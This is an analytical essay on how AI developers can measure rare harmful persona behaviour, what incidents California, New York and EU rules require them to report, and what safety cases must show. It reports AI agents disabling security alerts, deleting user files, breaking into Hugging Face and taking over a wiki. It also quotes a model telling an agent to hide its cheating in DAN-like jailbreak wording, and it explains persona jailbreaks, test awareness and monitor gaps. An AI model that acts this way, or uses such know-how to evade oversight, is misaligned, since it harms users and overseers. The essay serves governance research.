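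$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of trials per file and $\rho$ measures how similar the results are within a file, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Even with a $\rho$ of 0.1, the 3 million trials give only as much information as about 30,000 independent ones. A clean result would then support a limit of roughly one in 10,000, a hundred times weaker than it first appeared. The developer would learn more from testing many different files a few times each.

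Agents with different files aren't fully independent either. They run on the same model, so an update can change all their behaviour overnight. One set of instructions can also quickly affect a whole service, as happened with Grok's bot. Agents on a social network may also pick up habits from each other's posts. A rate that a developer measured last month, with agents working alone, may therefore be out of date, however many trials it was based on.

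### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Developers may be able to avoid some of this testing by measuring near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a model's answers vary when it receives the same prompt repeatedly. Two settings files may both produce a polite email the first time, even if one would produce a threat once in 200 attempts and the other once in 20 million. A test that runs each file once can't detect this difference in risk.

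The researchers call this chance the "elicitation probability" of a prompt. If $p_i$ is the probability for prompt $i$, the chance of at least one harmful output from $n$ prompts is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

This is the same as the earlier formula when every prompt is equally risky. In practice, a few prompts usually contribute most of the risk, so the method estimates how risky the riskiest ones will be in a much larger sample.

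It first converts each probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, that increases with the risk. Let $Q(n)$ be the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. A result from the statistics of extreme events suggests that, for many kinds of data, the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

$$\log \frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b$$

Jones and colleagues estimate $a$ and $b$ from the ten highest scores in a small test and extend the line. A test of 1,000 prompts directly measures the worst prompt in 1,000, and the extended line estimates the worst in 100,000.

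They first tried this on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest risk among 90,000, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the data. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a developer overconfident.

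Their second experiment is much closer to the case of a configured persona. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts that specified a variety of personalities and asked for help in fields such as sales and medicine. None of these prompts was an attack, just as the man in the chess league wasn't attacking his agent. The researchers then gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They counted a system prompt as harmful if it made the model more likely than not to choose that answer.

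When no prompt in the small test was harmful, the method's estimate of how common harmful prompts would be in the larger set was typically wrong by a factor of about 11, while the simpler method's estimate was wrong by a factor of more than 10,000. A factor of 11 is large for a developer near its limit, since an estimate of 10 threats a day could mean one or 110, but it is small enough to distinguish a model that makes 10 threats a day from one that makes 10,000.

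The researchers acknowledge that the questions are a weaker guide to what an agent with access to email would do. A model that picks a power-seeking answer in a quiz may not seek power in a real task, and a model that avoids such answers might still do so. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model. A useful next step would be to repeat the experiment with current agents, realistic personality files and an inbox full of ordinary disputes.

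Open-ended behaviour would take more computation to test than multiple-choice answers, whose probabilities the researchers could read directly from the model. To look for useful instructions in complete answers, they had to generate at least 100 answers for each of 10,000 prompts, or at least a million in total. They expect to reduce the computation by spending less of it on prompts that look harmless.

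The method also assumes that future prompts will resemble those in the test. The team extended its forecasts by at most three orders of magnitude, for example from 100 prompts to almost 100,000, and argued that forecasts for billions of prompts would need only a little more extrapolation. I'm less confident, because new kinds of users and agents appear as a service grows, and a straight line through ten test results can't account for a style of personality file that nobody has written yet. The researchers also suggest applying the method to live traffic, which should help because the sample would change along with the users.

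### Whether a suitable prompt always exists

Instead of setting an acceptable rate, a developer might require that no prompt can bring out a harmful character. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, this requirement cannot be met for any behaviour that training has made rare but not eliminated.

Their proof treats a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part, $P_-$, and a well-behaved part, $P_+$:

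$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

The number $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad part before anyone types anything, and training may have made it very small. When the model reads a prompt, the weights change according to how well each part would have predicted the text. If a sentence is much more typical of the bad part, it counts as evidence for the bad part, just as a line of pirate slang is evidence that a pirate is speaking. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

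$$\frac{\text{weight of } P_-}{\text{weight of } P_+} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

where $s$ is the prompt. Suppose that each sentence typical of the bad part increases the logarithm of the last fraction by at least $\beta$ on average. The odds then grow exponentially with the length of the prompt, so even a tiny $\alpha$ doesn't offer much protection. The theorem guarantees that there is a prompt of

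$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences that makes the whole model behave almost as badly as the bad part, where $\epsilon$ is the remaining difference in behaviour.

The researchers' experiments suggested values of $\beta$ between 5 and 20. With $\beta = 5$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a bad part with a weight of one in a million, the formula gives a prompt length of 3.5 sentences. If further training made the bad part a thousand times rarer, a prompt of about five sentences would be enough. Training that greatly reduces a model's average rate of bad behaviour may therefore give very little protection against someone who knows what to type.

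The proof depends on several assumptions that may not hold for real models. The bad part must be distinct enough from the good part that each new sentence keeps favouring it, and it must go on behaving badly whatever it reads. Real characters seem easier to change. In the *ContextEcho* experiments, one short exchange largely restored models that had drifted during long coding sessions. The theorem also doesn't apply if training removes the bad part completely, and it covers only the model, not the filters, monitors and approval steps that a company can add.

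To test whether something similar happens in practice, Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to be disagreeable, used it to write prompts, and gave these to the original. The original began to behave like the disagreeable copy after about three sentences, close to the theory's prediction. Standing instructions to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. The retrained copy was only a stand-in for the "bad part", because nobody knows how to extract one from a real model. But the experiment shows that the prompts can be short and that someone can produce them.

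In the first version of the paper, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) also divided the model into many personas. They concluded that asking a model to imitate a badly behaved persona can produce bad behaviour more efficiently than asking for it directly. That fits the high success rates of persona jailbreaks. It also helps explain accidents, because a user can ask for a character without having its worst behaviour in mind.

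The theorem is about prompts that an adversary can find, and it gives no estimate of how often ordinary users will write them. In conversation, a model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for the good part, so the user has to supply more bad text to overcome them, which someone chatting about chess or asking about pi usually won't do. The theorem gives developers a good reason not to promise that a harmful character can never appear, but they can still make it very unlikely in ordinary use.

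### Choosing a limit on propensity

A workable limit could apply to the rate $M$ introduced earlier, which covers only harm that ordinary users didn't ask for. The limit should be lower for more severe harm. Ten rude emails a day among 10 million conversations may be tolerable, but ten attempts a day to hack a hospital would not be, even if most failed. The limit should also fall as the number of users grows, so a developer would have to check it again whenever a product became much more popular.

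A low average rate of harm across a service can hide a much higher rate among users of one file. Suppose that 1,000 owners use the same personality file, each of their agents sends 20 emails a day, and one email in 10,000 contains a threat. The file causes two threats a day. If the service handles 10 million conversations a day, this adds only 0.2 per million to the average, so the model could stay under a limit of one in a million. Yet the file's own rate is 100 times that limit. A second limit, applied separately to each widely shared prompt or file, would catch this. The developer could enforce it by looking for files that many accounts have in common.

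Exceeding a limit wouldn't always require the developer to retrain the model. The developer could instead require approval before an agent writes to strangers, which would lower $q$ in the formula at the start of this section even if the agent attempted threats just as often. It could also withhold personality files from agents with email access until it has fixed the problem.

OpenAI already collects some of the evidence a limit like this would need. Its *How we measure alignment* describes fixed tests for known failures, such as attacking systems outside an agent's task or misleading users. It also describes observations from real use and AI agents that search for new failures. The company says it can't test a model in every possible environment and is working on coverage of longer interactions, where drifted personas are most likely to appear.

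A recent study suggests that even a very large test could give the wrong rate. Models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Models often recognise that they are in a test, but most people would expect them to behave better when they do. The models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing them. But a developer that has to stay below one incident in a million needs the actual rate, and would have to check its test results against what the model does with real users.

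## Which events developers must report

A developer that monitors how its model behaves with real users will eventually find harmful characters, but it must report very few of them to a government. The main reporting rules are in California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and a code of practice under the EU's AI Act. None of their current definitions of a reportable event mentions misuse or misalignment. Whether a developer must report an event depends mostly on how much harm it caused, and a harmful character usually causes too little to qualify.

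The duty to report falls on the developers of very large models, not on an agent's owner. The two state laws cover models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations, while the EU presumes that its rules apply above $10^{25}$. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter said in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. An agent running on a small free model is probably outside all three sets of rules.

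### California's "critical safety incident"

SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, changes or copies out a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
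- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out this behaviour don't count.

The clause about weights is irrelevant here, because a prompt or a settings file leaves the weights alone. The catastrophic risk clause depends on a further definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's activities will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident". The model must also be doing one of the following:

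- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or doing what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evading the control of its developer or user

Nobody was supervising the pirate captain's agent when it wrote its threat, but the threat frightened only one chess player, which falls far short of 50 casualties.

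SB 53's wording about oversight partly reproduces the distinction between misuse and misalignment. If a criminal uses an agent to extort money from companies and approves every message, he is supervising it, so the extortion wouldn't meet this part of the definition even if the losses passed $1 billion. But help with a biological weapon counts however closely a person directs the model. The law therefore covers misuse involving weapons of mass destruction, but covers extortion and hacking mainly when the model acts unsupervised.

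The Act is less clear about a criminal who orders the extortion and then leaves the agent to it. His order could count as a meaningful human intervention, but a regulator could also argue that giving an order is different from overseeing how the agent carries it out. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", and lawyers could reasonably argue for either interpretation.

A harmful character is most likely to become reportable under the clause on loss of control, because that clause requires only one injury. SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control". If it means that nobody can stop the model, almost no character qualifies, because owners can switch off their agents and users can close the chat. OpenAI's governance framework uses a wider definition that includes being unable to direct a model reliably. Under that definition, a developer might have to report a death that followed months of conversation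 with a drifted persona. The narrower definition seems closer to what legislators intended, since their findings list loss of control alongside AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks.

The deception clause applies only if the model deceives its developer, whether or not any harm results. The captain only threatened a stranger, so the clause doesn't cover his case. But if an owner wrote a character who enjoys outwitting his makers, the agent might disable a monitor. The clause has an exception for tests but none for users' requests, so the owner's request wouldn't excuse the developer from reporting this.

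### What happened to "at the request of a user"

New York's original law did refer to what the user had asked for. The version that lawmakers passed in June 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), required developers to report any "safety incident". This meant either a known case of "critical harm" or a lesser event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm was the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from certain crimes by an unsupervised model. The lesser events were a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", "unauthorized use of a frontier model", incidents involving the model's weights, and critical failures of the developer's controls.

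The phrase about the user's request roughly describes misalignment, and "unauthorized use" roughly describes misuse. When a user has configured a persona, whether he requested a behavior depends on how broadly "behavior" is defined. The man in the chess league requested an agent that acts like a pirate who never backs down, but he never requested that it send a threat. The narrower meaning, which covers only the specific act, is more sensible, because a developer could otherwise dismiss nearly anything an agent did in character as something the owner had requested.

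Personas that drift during a chat would have been harder to fit under the wording. ChatGPT only replied to Allan Brooks's messages, so a developer could have argued that every reply came at his request and that none of them was autonomous. Brooks hadn't asked for false claims about encryption, but the wording doesn't distinguish between requesting an answer and requesting what it contains.

New York later dropped the phrase. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the text with California's law or veto it. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, then agreed on a compromise that used much of California's text. The Assembly bill to carry this out, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the 2025 article with a new one. Its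 definition of a critical safety incident matches California's almost word for word and contains neither "at the request of a user" nor "unauthorized use". Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* confirms that the final law aligned some key definitions with California's.

When the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, New York developers will therefore not have to work out what a user requested before deciding whether to report. But the amendment also dropped most lesser events from the reporting requirement. Under the 2025 text, an incident that did little harm could be reportable because it was evidence of a larger danger. Only the deception clause keeps that basis for reporting. The amendment also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

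### "Serious incidents" in the EU

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It uses the Act's definition of a serious incident, which SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces. An incident or malfunction involving an AI system is serious if it causes one of these results, even indirectly:

- someone's death or serious damage to their health
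- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under the code, a single death is enough to require a report, even if no one has lost control of the model. Its safety chapter (*Code of Practice for GPAI*, 2025) specifies that harm to health can be mental, physical or both. These terms make the code much more relevant than the state laws to drifted personas. If a chatbot encouraged a user's delusions for months and he had a severe breakdown, a developer that had signed the code should probably report it.

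The clause on fundamental rights is the hardest to interpret. It doesn't include the word "serious", so developers might have to report even a small infringement. The pirate captain's agent looked up where a stranger worked and used the information to threaten him, and a lawyer could argue that this infringed EU data protection law. It's unclear who would have broken that law, though, because it mostly exempts people who handle data for purely personal purposes.

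The code also requires developers to look for incidents. They must check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and make it easy for users and others to report problems. A developer that did this would have had a good chance of finding Scott Shambaugh's account of the agent that attacked him. It might not have recognised its own model, though, because the agent had run on several companies' models.

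The table compares the four texts.

| Rule | Harm or evidence needed | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in losses; one death or injury for loss of control or tampering with weights; no actual harm for deceiving the developer | 15 days after discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage; or a lesser event showing an increased risk of this | 72 hours | The attorney general and the state's homeland security and emergency services division |
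| RAISE Act from January 2027 | As in SB 53 | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU code | One death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach; or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

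California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York allows 72 hours, and that period can start earlier, as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In both states, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

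### One extortion under each rule

Suppose the chess league's agent runs on a model large enough for all these rules to apply. It emails the stranger and threatens to write to his employer unless he pays $500. He pays. This case has three versions. In the first, the owner told the agent to get money out of the stranger by threatening him. In the second, the owner wrote only the pirate captain's character. In the third, he wrote no character, and the agent became hostile over several weeks of arguments with other clubs.

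The table also covers the case where the threat gives the stranger a heart attack. Its answers are interpretations of each text's wording, not rulings by a regulator.

| Rule and outcome | Owner asked for the extortion | Owner asked only for the character | Owner asked for neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act; stranger loses $500 | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |
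| SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act; stranger has a heart attack | Probably not reportable, since the agent obeyed its owner | Depends on the meaning of "loss of control" | Depends on the meaning of "loss of control" |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025; either outcome | Possibly reportable as "unauthorized use" | Possibly reportable as behaviour that no user requested | Possibly reportable as behaviour that no user requested |
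| EU code; stranger loses $500 | Probably not reportable, unless it infringed fundamental-rights obligations | The same | The same |
| EU code; stranger has a heart attack | Reportable within 15 days | Reportable within 15 days | Reportable within 15 days |

If the only loss is $500, the owner's request makes no difference under current state laws, because the harm is too small in every version. The request matters once someone is hurt. An agent that carries out its owner's criminal order is still under his control, but one that makes up its own crime arguably isn't. The version in which he asked only for the character falls between these, because he chose the agent's temper but not its victim or demand.

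All three "possibly" answers for the 2025 text depend on whether one threat is evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A developer would say that a $500 extortion is no evidence of the risk of a $1 billion one. The counterargument is that critical harm could come from a model committing crimes without human involvement, and this model has just committed one. The developer probably has the better argument about a single email. That argument would be much harder to sustain if thousands of agents were doing the same thing, so the old wording gave New York a way to learn about small incidents once they formed a pattern.

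Under the EU code, the owner's request affects the content of the report. An initial report must give the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the model involved. The developer later adds an analysis of the root cause, including "the inputs used" and any failure or circumvention of its safeguards. In the pirate captain case, the inputs would presumably include the settings file. The final report is due within 60 days after the developer resolves the incident, which gives the developer time to find out what the owner wrote and whether he ordered the threat.

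### How an incident at OpenAI reaches a regulator

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company handles potential incidents. OpenAI may learn of one through automated monitoring, an employee, a support ticket, a regulator, the press or a review of activity on or off its platform. Staff follow an internal response plan to decide whether the event is an "AI safety incident", how severe it is and which teams need to know. Response teams then contain the problem and establish its root cause, scope and impact. The company also checks whether any law requires it to report the incident or whether it should tell anyone voluntarily.

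OpenAI's internal definitions are broader than the legal ones, and it chose them to help staff make operational decisions. OpenAI could therefore treat the pirate captain's email as an incident and fix the problem without reporting it to a government. That may be the right result for one email, but the framework has no severity levels for incidents and no rule for when staff should treat many similar emails as one larger problem.

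Events in 2026 showed how much this procedure could leave out. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. Reuters reported in September that the company had known about the takeover and chosen not to disclose it, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI said the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* noted that a wiki full of agents doesn't clearly fit the EU code's categories of security breaches and serious harm.

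On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme, along with reports on six cases. Employees flag possible cases, and senior safety and alignment staff decide whether to investigate. One report described an unreleased model that wrote unauthorised instructions to an agent during training. The model told the agent to hide its cheating and added, "You are freed from the roles and identities that bind other chatbots." This wording closely resembles the DAN prompt, which users wrote to jailbreak ChatGPT.

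In this scheme, unlike under the state laws, the misalignment label can affect whether a case is reported. If OpenAI's staff decide that an owner's settings file caused a threat and call it misuse, the case may never enter a process for reporting misalignment. None of the cases that CNA lists appears to have started with a character that a user wrote. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators. Those criteria could specify how to handle cases in which a user asked for a character but not for the harm.

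OpenAI has also asked California to widen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would address incidents like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in was a cyberattack under the present definition, but it probably caused far less than $1 billion in damage. It might still be reportable under the deception clause if the agents deceived OpenAI to get past its controls. The amendment wouldn't cover a threatening email, because sending one doesn't require bypassing anyone's security.

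On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His claims, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), are for unfair or fraudulent business practices and public nuisance. They don't depend on whether the attack was a critical safety incident under SB 53, so a state can sue a developer over an event the developer didn't have to report.

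There is little official guidance on borderline cases. California's reporting portal is open to both developers and the public, so the stranger could submit a report himself. The portal's web page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, explains the law's purpose and links to its text but gives no examples of what qualifies. The European Commission has published draft guidance on serious incidents, summarised by the law firm Latham & Watkins, but it covers the AI Act's separate duties for high-risk systems, which generally don't include ordinary email agents.

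### How small events add up

Even with perfect guidance, a developer could follow the state laws exactly and never report a problem that affected millions of people. Let $h_i$ be the loss from event $i$ and $T$ the reporting threshold. A rule that considers each event separately requires a report only if

$$\max_i h_i > T$$

while a rule that adds up related events over some period requires one if

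$$\sum_i h_i > T$$

It would take just over two million $500 extortions to cross a $1 billion threshold. But if each one counts as a separate incident, the developer would still have nothing to report under the catastrophic risk clause.

Whether they are separate depends on the meaning of "single incident", which neither state defines. If all the agents used the same copied personality file, or turned hostile after the same update, a regulator could argue that the shared cause makes them one incident. The developer could answer that there were two million victims and many owners, and that the threats arrived on different days. Insurers have long had similar disputes. After the attack on the World Trade Center in 2001, they fought over whether two planes hitting two towers was one occurrence or two, and juries reached different answers for different insurers because the policies were worded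 differently.

A public database can group events more freely. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) recorded losses around the world as one "AI incident" after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and databases without their consent. The entry's AI-written explanation attributes the losses to "malfunction and misalignment" in how the model interpreted users' instructions and permissions. The entry has no legal effect, but it shows that scattered losses can look like one event when somebody collects them.

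California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual, anonymized summary of critical safety incidents from January 2027, and New York's new office must do so from January 2028. These summaries will include only incidents that met the legal definition, so they will leave out events that were individually too small to qualify. Both states exempt the individual reports from their public-records laws.

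The EU code comes closer. A developer's report on a serious incident should include any connected patterns from its monitoring, such as combined data on near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. If one of the captain's victims had a heart attack, the developer might therefore have to mention thousands of similar emails that did less harm. Without the heart attack, those emails would stay in the developer's own records. The code also allows a developer to report several similar incidents together, but only if each is serious in its own right.

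Regular reports of smaller events would fill this gap. Every three months, for example, a developer could report how many times its models had threatened someone outside the conversation without a user asking for it. At the earlier example's rate of 10 threats a day, that would be about 900 a quarter. If the threats were independent, the number would usually vary by about 30 from one quarter to the next. A jump to 1,100 after a new model came out would be a clear warning, even though no single threat would justify a regulator's attention.

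Such totals could mislead, because a company that searches carefully will find more incidents than one that doesn't. The report would therefore need to include how many conversations the company had, how many it checked and how. Companies might also hesitate to hand over figures that plaintiffs could use against them. The EU code partly addresses this worry, since its signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Counting incidents would also reduce privacy, because a developer can't count threats in private emails without some way of examining them.

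Aggregate reports would be more useful if they recorded what users had asked for instead of labelling each event as misuse or misalignment. For each group of similar incidents, the developer could state whether users had asked for the harmful act, only for a character, or for neither, and whether many of them had used the same prompt or settings file. A regulator could then see, for example, that one popular settings file for a pirate character had led to half of the threats reported that quarter.

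## What a safety case must show

Unlike an incident report, a safety case is made before anyone is hurt. It is a developer's argument that a system is safe, and it has to convince people who didn't build the system. In a set of sketches from 2024, Anthropic adopted the UK AI Safety Institute's definition, under which the argument must show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also defines safety relative to a given context. A full safety case could run to hundreds of pages, and ideally it would end with a bound on the probability of catastrophe that others could check.

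Harmful characters make it hard to define the context a safety case covers. The chess league's agent might be safe as the default assistant and unsafe as a pirate captain, with the same weights. A developer therefore has to state whether the safety case covers the agent with any settings file an owner might write, with some range of files, or only with no file. A case limited to the agent with no file would be the easiest to argue for, but it would leave out the settings files that bring out harmful characters.

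### The standard arguments

For misuse, Shah and colleagues describe two kinds of safety case. An "inability" case relies on tests showing that the model can't cause the harm, so the model needs no safeguards. If the model can cause it, the developer needs a "red teamed" case, in which a team attacks the safeguards and reports how far it got. Because real attackers may put in much more effort than the team does, the team might get full knowledge of the safeguards or attack a version with looser settings. Shah and colleagues also want the team to be separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that the two groups don't overlook the same problems.

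OpenAI lists three claims about malicious users and five about a misaligned model, with examples of the evidence for each.

| Risk | Claim | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Robustness: users can't get the dangerous help out of the model | Red-team success for a given effort; public rewards for finding jailbreaks |
| Misuse | Usage monitoring: monitors catch malicious users in time | Tests of detection; time taken to patch a known jailbreak |
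| Misuse | Trust-based access: the people with access won't use it for severe harm | Gradual release to wider groups, with careful monitoring for abuse |
| Misalignment | Lack of autonomous capability: the model can't carry out the harm by itself | Tests of long-range autonomy |
| Misalignment | Value alignment: the model applies human values in new settings "(without any instructions)" | Red-teaming; few unexpected failures in earlier releases |
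| Misalignment | Instruction alignment: the model follows even vague instructions, and these rule out severe harm | Large-scale use or realistic tests |
| Misalignment | System oversight: people and AI monitors detect and stop harmful actions | Tests in which red-teamers pose as a hostile agent |
| Misalignment | System architecture: the model lacks the access it would need | Attempts to get around the restrictions |

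A developer doesn't have to establish all of these claims. OpenAI asks that one or more claims address every plausible known route to severe harm. A developer could make the same claims about harm below OpenAI's threshold, such as a threatening email.

### Testing the misuse claims

The inability argument fails for a threatening email because a model can easily write one. Red-teaming is more promising, but it measures the wrong thing. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that it shows how difficult a dangerous capability is to reach, and that more research is needed to relate this difficulty to overall risk. Greater difficulty at least goes with lower risk from determined attackers, but a character that is hard to find on purpose may still turn up regularly by accident with ordinary users.

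If one settings file in a million produces an agent that threatens strangers, a red team trying files at random would probably give up long before finding one. But if a million owners each write a file, they will produce one such agent on average without trying to. OpenAI's robustness claim has this weakness, because red-team success for a given effort is poor evidence of how often users will produce harmful agents by accident.

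A developer could adapt the method by restricting the red team. It could ask ordinary people to write settings files for agents they would enjoy using, and forbid them from trying to cause trouble. Researchers would then run those agents through disputes, rejections and late replies. A harmful character that appeared in these tests would be far more worrying than one that took an expert a week to find.

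Trust-based access would admit the man in the chess league, who would pass any vetting. Gradual release might help, because the first few thousand owners would reveal some of the agent's bad characters while it was still writing to relatively few strangers.

The effectiveness of usage monitoring depends on what the monitor is designed to detect. One designed to detect harmful requests and jailbreak attempts would find neither in the pirate captain's settings. OpenAI would also monitor the model's responses, which could catch the threat if the developer had set the monitor to flag threats.

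### Testing the misalignment claims

A developer can't claim that an email agent lacks autonomy when people buy it to answer email without supervision. The claim may be true of an ordinary chatbot, but a lack of autonomy offers little protection against a drifted persona, because the user can act on what it says, as Allan Brooks did when he wrote to the computer scientists.

The value alignment claim looks more relevant. "Without any instructions" probably means that the model avoids harm even if nobody has told it to. That would be valuable, but the pirate captain's agent did have instructions, and they pushed it towards aggression. OpenAI's suggested evidence is broader than the claim, since red-teamers would also try adversarial requests. But a developer could test a model with no instructions and with hostile ones, and still miss friendly instructions that have a bad side effect. To cover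 these, the claim would have to be that the model applies human values whatever harmless character its owner has given it, and the tests would need many varied characters of this kind.

The evidence for value alignment can also get weaker from one model to the next. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety document for its newest models, which reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI also found the new models less resistant to jailbreaks, and adjusted what they refuse. A developer therefore has to recheck both the value alignment claim and the robustness claim for each new model.

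Instruction alignment can make harmful behavior worse. The agent followed the instruction never to back down, and nothing in the settings file prohibited threats. A model that followed the file more faithfully might have been even more aggressive. OpenAI responds that the developer's own rules for the model should forbid dangerous actions and take priority over what users write. This works only if the model keeps applying those rules while it plays a character.

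An agent can misapply an instruction even when no character is involved. OpenAI disclosed a case in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent applied this harmless instruction to monitoring notifications too and disabled security alerts, which the user almost certainly hadn't intended. When a persona drifts, there may be no relevant instruction at all. Still, OpenAI counts lying to appease a user as evidence against instruction alignment, so a developer couldn't ignore a chatbot that lies to flatter people.

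Claims about oversight and architecture are the most useful here, because neither kind depends on what the owner wanted. Oversight is difficult, though, because a monitor has to distinguish a joke threat emailed to a member of the chess league from a real threat to a stranger. The two emails may use almost the same words, so the monitor needs information about the recipient. Tests in which a red-teamer imitates a hostile agent may not show whether a monitor can make this distinction.

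### A combined argument for an email agent

Suppose a company sells an email agent and lets owners write its personality. It has set a limit on how many harmful emails it will accept that no owner asked for. Its safety case could make four claims:

1. Nearly all use falls within a range that the company has described and tested.
2. Within that range, the agent attempts serious harm that its owner didn't request in at most a fraction $r$ of conversations.
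3. The agent's permissions stop most attempts and limit the damage from the rest.
4. If the total is higher than expected, the company notices and corrects the problem within $t$ days.

Let $N$ be the number of conversations a day, $u$ the share of use outside the tested range, and $s$ the chance that an attempt gets past the permissions. If the company assumes the worst about untested use, the expected number of harmful emails before it corrects a problem is at most

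$$H = N\,(r + u)\,s\,t$$

With 10 million conversations a day, $r$ at one in a million, $s$ at 10% and a week to respond, perfect coverage would give a bound of 7 harmful emails. If one conversation in 10,000 falls outside the tested range, the bound rises to 707. Making the agent ten times safer within the range would then lower the bound only to about 701, while halving the untested share would lower it to 357.

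Assuming that every untested conversation leads to an attempt is very pessimistic. If only one in a hundred did, the total would be 14. But the company would need evidence for the one-in-a-hundred rate, and it has none about use it hasn't examined.

#### The range of ordinary use

The best evidence for the range is what people actually do. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had a different model write the next reply. Because real users had supplied the context, the researchers didn't have to guess which situations to include. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the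 method as an addition to red-teaming and targeted tests.

The sample still left out a lot of use. It covered only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from OpenAI's coding agent and from other companies' products. Someone confiding in a chatbot about a secret discovery might well choose a temporary chat. The gap would be larger for an email agent, because most of its work would involve messages from other people.

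This step is weakest for uses that don't exist yet. The company can't tell from past conversations what owners will write in a settings file it hasn't offered yet. The company could start with a small group of owners and add their files to the tests before letting more people in. After that, $u$ would depend on how quickly owners invented new kinds of characters.

#### The rate within that range

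Williams and colleagues then tested how well their method predicts rates. For GPT-5.4, they recorded forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real figures. They also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the true rate. For types of forbidden content whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether the rate rose or fell in 12 of 13 cases. Tests that used deliberately difficult prompts were correct in 7 of 13.

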